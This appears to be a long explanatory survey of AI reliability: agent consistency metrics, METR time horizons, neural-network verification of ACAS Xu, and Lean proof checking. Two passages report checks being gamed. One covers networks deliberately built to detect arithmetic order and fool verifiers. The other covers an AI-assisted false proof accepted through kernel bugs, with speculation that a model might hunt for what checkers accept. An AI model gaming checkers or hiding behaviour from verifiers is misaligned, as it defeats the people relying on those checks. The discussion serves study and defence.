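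Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading, which can pass one run and fail another of the same quality. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

The pass mark is also strict, since a submission must meet all of a task's criteria. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts at the restaurant task chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because they did not name the files they based the decision on, which the request had asked for. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw, so whether a task counts as reliably solved can depend on the software around the model. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and rejecting outdated information, Astra's average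 rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

### The same actions in a different order

Pass^k records only whether each run succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics that also cover how an agent works, how it copes with changed conditions, and how bad its failures are.

| Property | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome; use the same kinds of action equally often; take actions in the same order; use similar amounts of time and money |
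| Robustness | how much accuracy survives tool failures; changed data formats and tool names; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; a combined measure of both (the Brier score) |
| Safety | how often runs break no rules; how severe the violations are when they occur |

If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, outcome consistency for that task is

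(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It is also 1 for no successes, where pass^k would be 0.

Suppose an airline agent checks a customer's identity, looks up the booking, cancels it and issues a refund. On a second run it looks up the booking before checking the identity, then continues as before. Both runs contain the same four actions, so they match perfectly on the frequency of actions. To compare the order, Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer one. Two of the four actions need replacing here, so the order score is 0.5. An auditor might care about the difference because the agent opened a booking in the second run before it knew who was asking.

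They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. The benchmarks were GAIA, which asks questions that need web browsing and work with files, and the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Across runs, the agents repeated the mix of actions much more consistently than the order. Khatchadourian's financial agents had similarly often reached the same decision through different sequences of tool calls.

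Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Confidence became better calibrated, meaning that agents claiming 80% confidence came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. On GAIA, though, their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

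How far reliability lagged depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score. The score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so the robustness part of the score had little room to rise. Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, even though they handled tool failures well.

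Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the project's own summary, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The formula for outcome consistency may also explain part of this. Over many runs, a weak model with a 5% chance of success on every task would score about 0.81, while a strong one with an 80% chance would score 0.36. Most people would still prefer the strong model, so the metric needs to be read alongside accuracy or pass^k.

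Five runs per task can reveal large inconsistencies but will usually miss small ones. An agent that fails once in 100 attempts will succeed in all five runs about 95% of the time. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work but unfit to run unattended.

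### Easy questions

Inconsistent success also occurs on easy tasks and in models working without tools. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept each question to a single exchange so that tools and harnesses could not affect the result.

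The questions come in families of four close variants. On single tries, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the lenient version of the measure, which counts a family as solved if the model succeeds at least once, so their failures were on kinds of question they could answer. On ShellBench, by contrast, Astra failed all three attempts in a quarter of cases.

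Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% follows from requiring several right answers instead of one. If four independent answers each had a 97% chance of being right, all four would be right only 88.5% of the time. The gap was far wider for weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points between the lenient and strict measures for the worst of the 18.

The scores also don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the set overrepresents questions that models find difficult. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the picture and then reasoned from that mistake.

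### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how task length affects success by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then running models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, takes human programmers about eight hours. The model has to write specialised graphics-chip code for a trading program without changing what the program does.

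To find the horizon, METR fits a smooth curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, S(t) is the model's success rate on tasks of that length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%.

A model with an 80% time horizon of half an hour succeeds in 80% of attempts across tasks of that length. Unlike pass^k, this doesn't measure whether the model succeeds every time it repeats a task. The model could reach 80% by always solving four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the rest. METR's data show a tendency toward this pattern. One analysis found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent.

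In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The length of task a model can complete 80% or 99% of the time depends on the shape of the curve relating its success rate to task length.

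The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. (Statisticians call this risk the hazard.) Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

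S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding formula from the ledger, with minutes in place of steps. Setting S(t) to 80% gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h

so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the formula gives 3.2 hours at 80% and only about 9 minutes at 99%.

Measured gaps can be much wider than 3 to 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. Ord's model would have predicted about 93 minutes at 80%, given the 50% figure.

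A single ratio like this is uncertain, because METR had few tasks long enough to measure the 50% horizon precisely. METR (2026) says that the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was originally 4.4 times the estimate, and still 2.3 times after METR enlarged the set of tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Researchers who later fitted more flexible curves to METR's data still found slower declines than a constant hazard implies. One set of fits for leading models corresponds to ratios between about 3.5 and 6.6 to 1.

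### Why the gap is wider than 3 to 1

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. An agent that has understood the request and set up its files might find the rest easier. In 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half, and that neither ever changes. At 42 minutes its overall success rate is

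(0.62 + 0.98) / 2 = 80%

and it reaches 50% at about 3.7 hours, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. As with the fragile documents in the editing test, the hard group has fewer and fewer successes left to lose, so the overall curve flattens although the hazard never falls within a task. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proves the stronger result that, under METR's type of curve, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or even rising whenever the ratio is more than 4 to 1. More single runs would measure the curve more precisely but could not distinguish these cases.

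Repeated runs can show whether the hazard stays constant, falls or rises during a task. If it is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a failure. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, one long run is safer than several short ones of the same total length, and the horizon for four successes should shrink by more than a factor of four. If the hazard rises, the horizon should shrink by less than a factor of four.

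Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which this horizon was, on average across models, only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. This suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard for five frontier models in METR's first data set. In the enlarged set, the result depends on whether the human times were measured or estimated.

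Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launched several runs at once and a server fault stopped them all, their shared failure would look like evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao compared runs from different batches to avoid this. A harder problem is that the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. If some eight-hour tasks are trivial for an agent and some ten-minute tasks are nearly impossible, repeated runs will mostly agree at every length, regardless of how the hazard changes within a task.

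Zhao concludes that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths. The running-sum experiment does this, and without reasoning tokens, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. METR's tasks are much more varied, and an agent that can run tests and correct its mistakes may behave differently.

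## Proving what an aircraft collision-avoidance network will do

Repeated runs can show how often a system fails, but not prove that it never will. For some small neural networks, a program called a verifier can prove that no input within stated limits leads to a forbidden output. Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

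The original design looks up its advice in a table that takes more than 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores "clear of conflict" and four turn advisories, weak or strong to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

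Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, those simulations would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500,000 encounters of that kind, by the same calculation used for Lee's room-swap certificates. A proof covers every input in the region it describes, including untested ones.

### One property in words and symbols

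Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. The third requires that when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

then

COC > min(WL, WR, SL, SR)

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and v_own and v_int are the speeds in feet per second. θ is the direction of the intruder and ψ is its relative heading, both in radians. COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four are the scores for the turns.

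This property is weaker than it sounds. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet or pass in less than a second. A turn of three degrees per second will make little difference in that time. Checking the property can expose a gross error in the network, but it doesn't cover the advice given twenty seconds earlier, when a turn could still help.

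To prove the property, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input within the limits that gives COC the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

### Splitting cases at each unit

The networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with two of them:

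y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the verifier has to prove that y is never more than 1. Each unit can be as large as 1, so if the verifier bounds them separately, it can only prove that y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two units are never both positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs zero and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1.

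Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, can decide the question exactly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

Most of these combinations never need checking. If a unit's input is positive throughout the region, the unit is always on, and the verifier doesn't have to split it. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, also postpones the remaining splits. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit only after five repairs. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The third property held on all 42 networks to which it applied, after 52,080 splits and just under eight hours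 of computing.

Other properties were harder to prove. The first property took more than four days to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. For the eighth property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output did not match the original table, a fault that simulations had also suggested.

The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because they tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. The researchers later judged this behavior acceptable, so the error was in the specification.

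### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

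1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds the results of all n clauses. An input that makes this sum equal to n solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, but they can also take values in between. The paper adds extra units to exclude those values, but as printed, these units still allow 0.5. The proof is easy to repair with the two-unit network above, which computes a number's distance from zero. For an input a, applying this network to a − 0.5 gives 0.5 only when a is 0 or 1, so the property can require that result.

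NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier could still be fast on most networks people want to check. Verifiers have become much faster since 2017.

### What verifiers can handle

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest round, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Some of the 47 violations aren't real faults, because the competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out on purpose.

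These are some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters in each network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
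| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only one pixel of an image, which probably leaves most units fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers multiply varying quantities by each other, so fixing a few units doesn't make them linear. The comparison is also uneven because the easy problems had been removed from the transformer and TinyImageNet sets.

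Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is uncertain because the proposers had also removed the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave wrong answers to 10 problems elsewhere in the competition. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

A verifier is a program that may contain bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers. Its organisers eventually want every claim that a property holds to come with a proof that another program can check. Such proofs would be especially important for a tool like Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck came second and had no recorded wrong answers.

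### From one output to a whole flight

The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single output. In flight, the advice changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. Six of the ten properties held on every network that Katz and colleagues checked, but that doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole loop. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so that the network gives one advisory for each cell, and worked backwards from collisions to find which states could lead to one. When they couldn't prove the system safe, they made the grid finer. Eventually they found encounters in which the aircraft also collide under the original system, without rounding.

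A verifier can also work forwards. It starts with the set of all states the system might be in, computes every state it could reach after one step, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a collision, the system is safe for that number of steps. The exact sets quickly become complicated, so the verifier usually encloses each one in a simple shape such as a box. A proof of safety is still valid, because the box contains every state the system can reach, although it also contains some that the system can't.

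This excess can grow at every step. Take a square whose corners are at (±1, ±1), and suppose that each step rotates it by 45 degrees about its centre. After one step, the corners lie on the axes, at a distance of √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around them extends √2 in each direction, so its sides are √2 times as long as those of the original square. If the verifier now rotates the whole box and boxes it again, the sides grow by another factor of √2. After n steps they have grown by

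(√2)^n

which is 1,024 after 20 steps. The true set has not grown at all. In fact, after every second step it is exactly the original square again.

Smaller rotations also widen the box, but more slowly. When an aircraft turns, everything around it rotates in the aircraft's frame of reference. In a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, a verifier that drew a new box every second would have a box about 4.6 times as wide after a minute. Unlike drift in a recurrent memory, this growth affects only what the verifier can prove, but a box that wide would include collisions even if the aircraft were safe.

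CORA, one of the tools in the competition, avoids the excess from rotation by using zonotopes, shapes that remain zonotopes when rotated. The rotated square would therefore keep its true size. However, if the network advises a left turn for some states in a set and a right turn for others, the verifier has to follow both cases separately. With five advisories, 20 decisions could produce up to 5^20 sets, about 95 trillion. Merging sets reduces their number but adds excess again.

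### Proving safety for any number of steps

An invariant avoids following the steps at all. In the rotation example, let the invariant be that the state stays inside the circle

x² + y² ≤ 2

The starting square fits inside this circle, and a rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre. The state therefore never leaves the circle, by the induction Hoare used for loops. If the danger begins at a distance of 1.5 from the centre, the system is always safe, because the circle's radius is √2, or about 1.41. The box method fails after one step, because the corners of the new box are at a distance of 2.

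Engineers often express such an invariant as a barrier certificate, a function B of the state s that satisfies three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 after the next step.

For the rotation, B = x² + y² − 2. The three conditions involve at most one step of the system, so a verifier can join the controller, the equations of motion and B into one large function and check the conditions with the methods it uses for a single output. The result doesn't get weaker as the number of steps grows, so there is no horizon to calculate.

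Finding B is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network to act as B, then use a verifier to check whether it satisfies the conditions. If it doesn't, they can train it further on the counterexample. The cersyve problem set in the 2026 competition contains 12 networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. For each network, the verifier has to decide whether the certificate respects the safety limits and stays valid after every step, for all states within a bounded region. Three tools settled all 12 cases, finding six certificates valid and six invalid.

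Another set concerns a small drone and uses a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If it does, the drone stays in the region where V is below its starting value and settles at its target. The verifier checks ring-shaped regions where V lies between two limits. Two tools resolved all 80 cases, finding that the condition held in 68 and failed in 12. A small neural network trained to approximate the drone replaced the equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

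These systems have at most a few thousand parameters and six state variables. Certificates of this kind can cover any number of steps, but the size of the system is still limited.

### When the deployed network computes something else

A proof can also fail because the aircraft's computer does different arithmetic from the verifier. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds after every operation. Suppose a unit computes

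(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000

With real numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 1. In 32-bit floating point, numbers of this size are 8 apart, so the sum in brackets rounds back to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. If the program subtracts first and then adds the 1, the result is 1. A unit that does this calculation can act as a hidden switch. The network behaves well when the unit outputs 1, which is the only case the proof covers, and misbehaves on hardware where it outputs 0.

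Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding can undermine proofs even for networks nobody has tampered with. They found small changes that made the running network misclassify images, even though a verifier had certified those images as safe from any such change.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. The networks misled every verifier tested. Some verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but this only ensures that their bounds contain the real-number result. In the example above, the bounds would contain 1, but the deployed network would still output 0.

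Such networks are a danger mainly when someone has a motive to build them. In an honestly trained network as small as those in ACAS Xu, rounding errors are tiny, and a proof that leaves a clear margin between the scores would probably still hold. Katz and colleagues still warned that their tool did not guarantee correct results, because it used floating-point arithmetic. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it exceeded one millionth.

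Proving something about the deployed program requires knowing its exact order of operations. The batch-invariant kernels that make language models repeatable fix that order, which would also help a verifier. But Szász and colleagues argue that proofs about the deployed arithmetic require much more computation. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, report that its results on ordinary processors do account for floating-point execution, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses this problem.

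The competition organisers also had to deal with rounding, so in 2026 they began checking every counterexample with one fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still be valid on one system and invalid on another.

### What aviation rules ask of software

Aviation authorities have approved safety-critical software for decades without requiring a mathematical proof. The main standard, DO-178C, sets out how to develop and check such software. Developers first write requirements for the whole program, then refine them until a programmer can turn them directly into code. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and tests must show that the program meets each requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers have to examine equipment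 failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

The tests must also exercise the code thoroughly, which the standard calls structural coverage. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program gives a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. If some code never runs during testing, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

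A trained network can satisfy much of this. Its weights are fixed once training ends, it performs the same multiplications for every input, and its memory use is known in advance. A network like those in ACAS Xu is deterministic, provided its software always adds in the same order. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on its AI working group's page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but this doesn't apply to such a network.

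The main difficulty is tracing the weights to requirements. No particular weight among the 13,000 corresponds to the requirement to turn right when an intruder approaches from the left, because training sets all the weights together. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise describes DO-178 as insufficient for AI, because data take the role that requirements have in conventional development.

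A network easily satisfies structural coverage, but this shows almost nothing about what the network will do. Its program is a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. One ordinary input is likely to run every line and take both branches of the comparison with zero. Even if a developer treated each of the 300 units as a separate decision, a handful of tests might turn every unit both on and off while trying almost none of the 2^300 on-off combinations.

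For ACAS Xu, the original table provides a reference for every entry it contains. Few trained networks replace something so explicit, but developers can still prove selected properties of the others. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to the competition that use sensor readings taken during flight to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The properties require, for example, that small errors in the readings don't change the estimate much. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. Such proofs can support certification, but they cover far less than a full set of requirements.

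### Where the new rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules are meant to apply the trustworthiness requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation, and they cover systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

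In June 2026, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of its technical guidance. This version adds "advanced automation", in which AI systems act with little or no real-time human intervention. An unmanned aircraft that automatically followed its network's advice could fall into this class, unless a remote pilot supervised it closely enough.

The technical standard that would do for learned systems what DO-178C does for conventional software is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, began work in 2019 on the standard, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In July 2026, a EUROCAE web page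 still listed the standard as a draft. The committee plans EUROCAE companion documents for June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning.

*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* sets out the machine learning development process at the core of the standard. EASA's approach likewise asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and test how well the model handles inputs it has not seen. They must then monitor the system in service. The resulting evidence about data and performance makes up for some of the missing traceability. It can justify confidence in a system, but unlike a proof of an ACAS Xu property, it doesn't establish what the network will do on every input.

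### Why language models are different

Size is the most obvious obstacle to verifying a large language model. Qwen3-235B, the model that wrote 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. It uses the kind of attention layers that made even transformers with two or three layers hard to verify. It also generates text in a loop, one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

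Faster verifiers might reduce these obstacles, but they wouldn't provide a specification. The ACAS Xu property sets limits on distances, angles and speeds, and its conclusion compares five scores. Nobody has written comparable inequalities for "the user is asking for medical advice" or "the answer is not misleading", so a verifier can't prove either.

The results for the competition's two sentence classifiers show how far researchers have got with language. One classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. Another model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They then reword the sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, convert those versions too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the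 correct answer everywhere in the box. This property held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed for 662.

A successful proof covers only the small classifier, not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. The box may also capture meaning imperfectly, leaving out a rewording that nobody thought of or including a sentence with a different meaning. Some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence at all.

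Some tasks that people give to language models are easy to specify exactly, such as computing a ledger's balance or making only legal moves in Towers of Hanoi. But the ledger reaches the model as text, so a proof about the model would have to cover every way of writing the same entries.

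## Machine-checked proofs and generated programs: checking the output instead of the network

A user can trust a language model's answer without a proof about the whole model if the answer comes with evidence that a simple program can check. For example, a model asked whether 8,051 is a prime number might answer "no, because 8,051 = 83 × 97". The user can confirm this with one multiplication, whereas a bare "no" would require them to trust the model or redo the work. The check works whether the model calculated the factors, guessed them or reproduced them from its training data.

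Computer scientists call an algorithm *certifying* if it returns a certificate with every answer, which is evidence that the answer is correct. A separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects the certificate. As long as the checker is correct, a faulty algorithm can waste time or fail to find an answer, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted. The checker is ordinary software, so it gives the same result for the same certificate every time, even if the model writes a different certificate on each run.

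Some answers need longer certificates. If a logic puzzle made of clauses has a solution, the solution is the certificate, and the checker only has to confirm that it satisfies each clause. If the puzzle has no solution, the certificate is a proof, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the clauses or from earlier steps. For example, suppose the clauses are "a or b", "not a or b" and "not b". The first two force b to be true, whether a is true or false, and this contradicts the third. The proof for a large puzzle may have millions of steps, but each is as easy to check as these.

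### How an unreliable model can write a correct proof

By the compounding formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has only a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000 correct steps in a row. If a checker examines each step as soon as the model writes it, and the model tries again after every rejection, the model needs an average of 1/0.99 attempts per step, or about 1,010 in total, and every step of the finished argument is valid. A model that was right only one time in ten would need about 10,000 attempts. Unlike voting, checking doesn't require errors to be independent, because the checker rejects an invalid step no matter how many times the model proposes it.

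The calculation leaves out the search for a useful step. A valid step may lead nowhere, just as a player of Towers of Hanoi can make legal moves forever without finishing. The newsletter *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Cobblestone, a system that uses a language model's candidate proofs to split the problem into simpler parts to address this. It then identifies which parts the model has proved and keeps working on the rest.

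### Lean and its kernel

Most mathematicians who write machine-checked proofs use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, turns what the author writes into a fully explicit proof in a minimal logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks every step. For the ledger's invariant, for example, the kernel checks that the proofs for the empty ledger and for each new entry are valid, and that together they meet the requirements for induction.

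Only the kernel has to be correct. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a natural fit for AI, because the kernel treats every proof it receives as untrusted.

Before AI could write machine-checked proofs, they took people a lot of work. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

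The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November, has roughly 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error, an unchecked text of that length would be error-free about once in 24 million attempts. Lean's developers ran the proof through their checker and reported full confidence in it the next day.

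### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is a program too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement would follow. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated definitions. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

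Lean users can guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second, independently written kernel. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of the main alternative, nanoda, because an unrelated bug made it accept the part of the proof that the official kernel never examined. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Two independent kernels are unlikely to let the same accidental mistake through, but they offer less protection against a capable model that searches for anything both will accept.

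*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends the strictest procedure for them. After the July bug, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several, all of which nanoda had caught, and Lean's developers fixed them. A project to prove the kernel correct is under way, but its proof does not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the July bug.

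### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within 24 hours. A sign error had broken the central argument of one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

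About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. (Xena is a project led by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.) This is very weak evidence that the checked manuscripts are more reliable, because all three withdrawals go back to one mistake, and a mistake placed at random would have landed among the manuscripts without code more often than not, since they were the majority. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign, unless the sign makes no difference to the argument.

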